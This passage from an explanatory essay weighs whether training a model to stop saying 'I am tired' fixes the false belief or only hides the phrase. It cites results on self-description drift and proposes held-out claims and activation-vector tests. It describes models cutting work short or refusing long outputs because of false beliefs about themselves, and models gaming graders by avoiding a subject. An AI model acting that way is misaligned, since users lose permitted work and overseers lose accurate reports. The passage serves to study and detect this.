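A sceptic could object that a model which stops saying "I need a break" may have learned only to avoid that sentence. The model might still hold the false belief and cut its work short because of it, and users would lose the one visible sign. If the model does have a state resembling fatigue, the training would hide that too. In the constitution, Anthropic writes that it wants to avoid Claude "masking or suppressing internal states it might have", including negative ones.

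The objection is right about some kinds of training. If a grader marks down every mention of tiredness, a model can score well by avoiding the subject, whether or not it would describe itself accurately. The models that Yang and colleagues trained on bare labels show that a self-description can also drift from the facts. In one case that the researchers followed through training, Qwen3-4B on science questions, the model's choices increasingly matched the original labels, which described an earlier state of the model, while its real ability fell.

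The objection applies much less to training that scores predictions, because a model can't get the reward without making a forecast. If it forecasts 30% on tasks it solves 60% of the time, the error worsens its Brier score, however the forecast is worded. The model might still learn to forecast well only on the scored tasks and keep its old beliefs everywhere else. Transfer to programming suggests that this needn't happen, although the 1.7B model's remaining overconfidence shows that the transfer was incomplete.

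A developer can find out which has happened by leaving some claims out of the training. For example, the training could cover tiredness and working time but not memory, long answers or running out of room. If the model stops saying it is tired but still refuses to write out 1,023 moves, it has probably learned only to avoid some phrases. If the untrained claims become rarer too, it has learned something more general about what it is. The model's behaviour is a more important test than its statements. An agent that no longer mentions its two-week estimate but still picks the small patch still relies on that estimate, and the experiment with the three notes would show this.

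For "I am tired", a developer could also test the "tired" vector before and after the training. If strengthening the vector still makes the model stop early, the training has probably changed only the model's wording. Until someone has checked this, it would be safer to let a model report that its recent answers contain more mistakes than to train it to always say that nothing is wrong.
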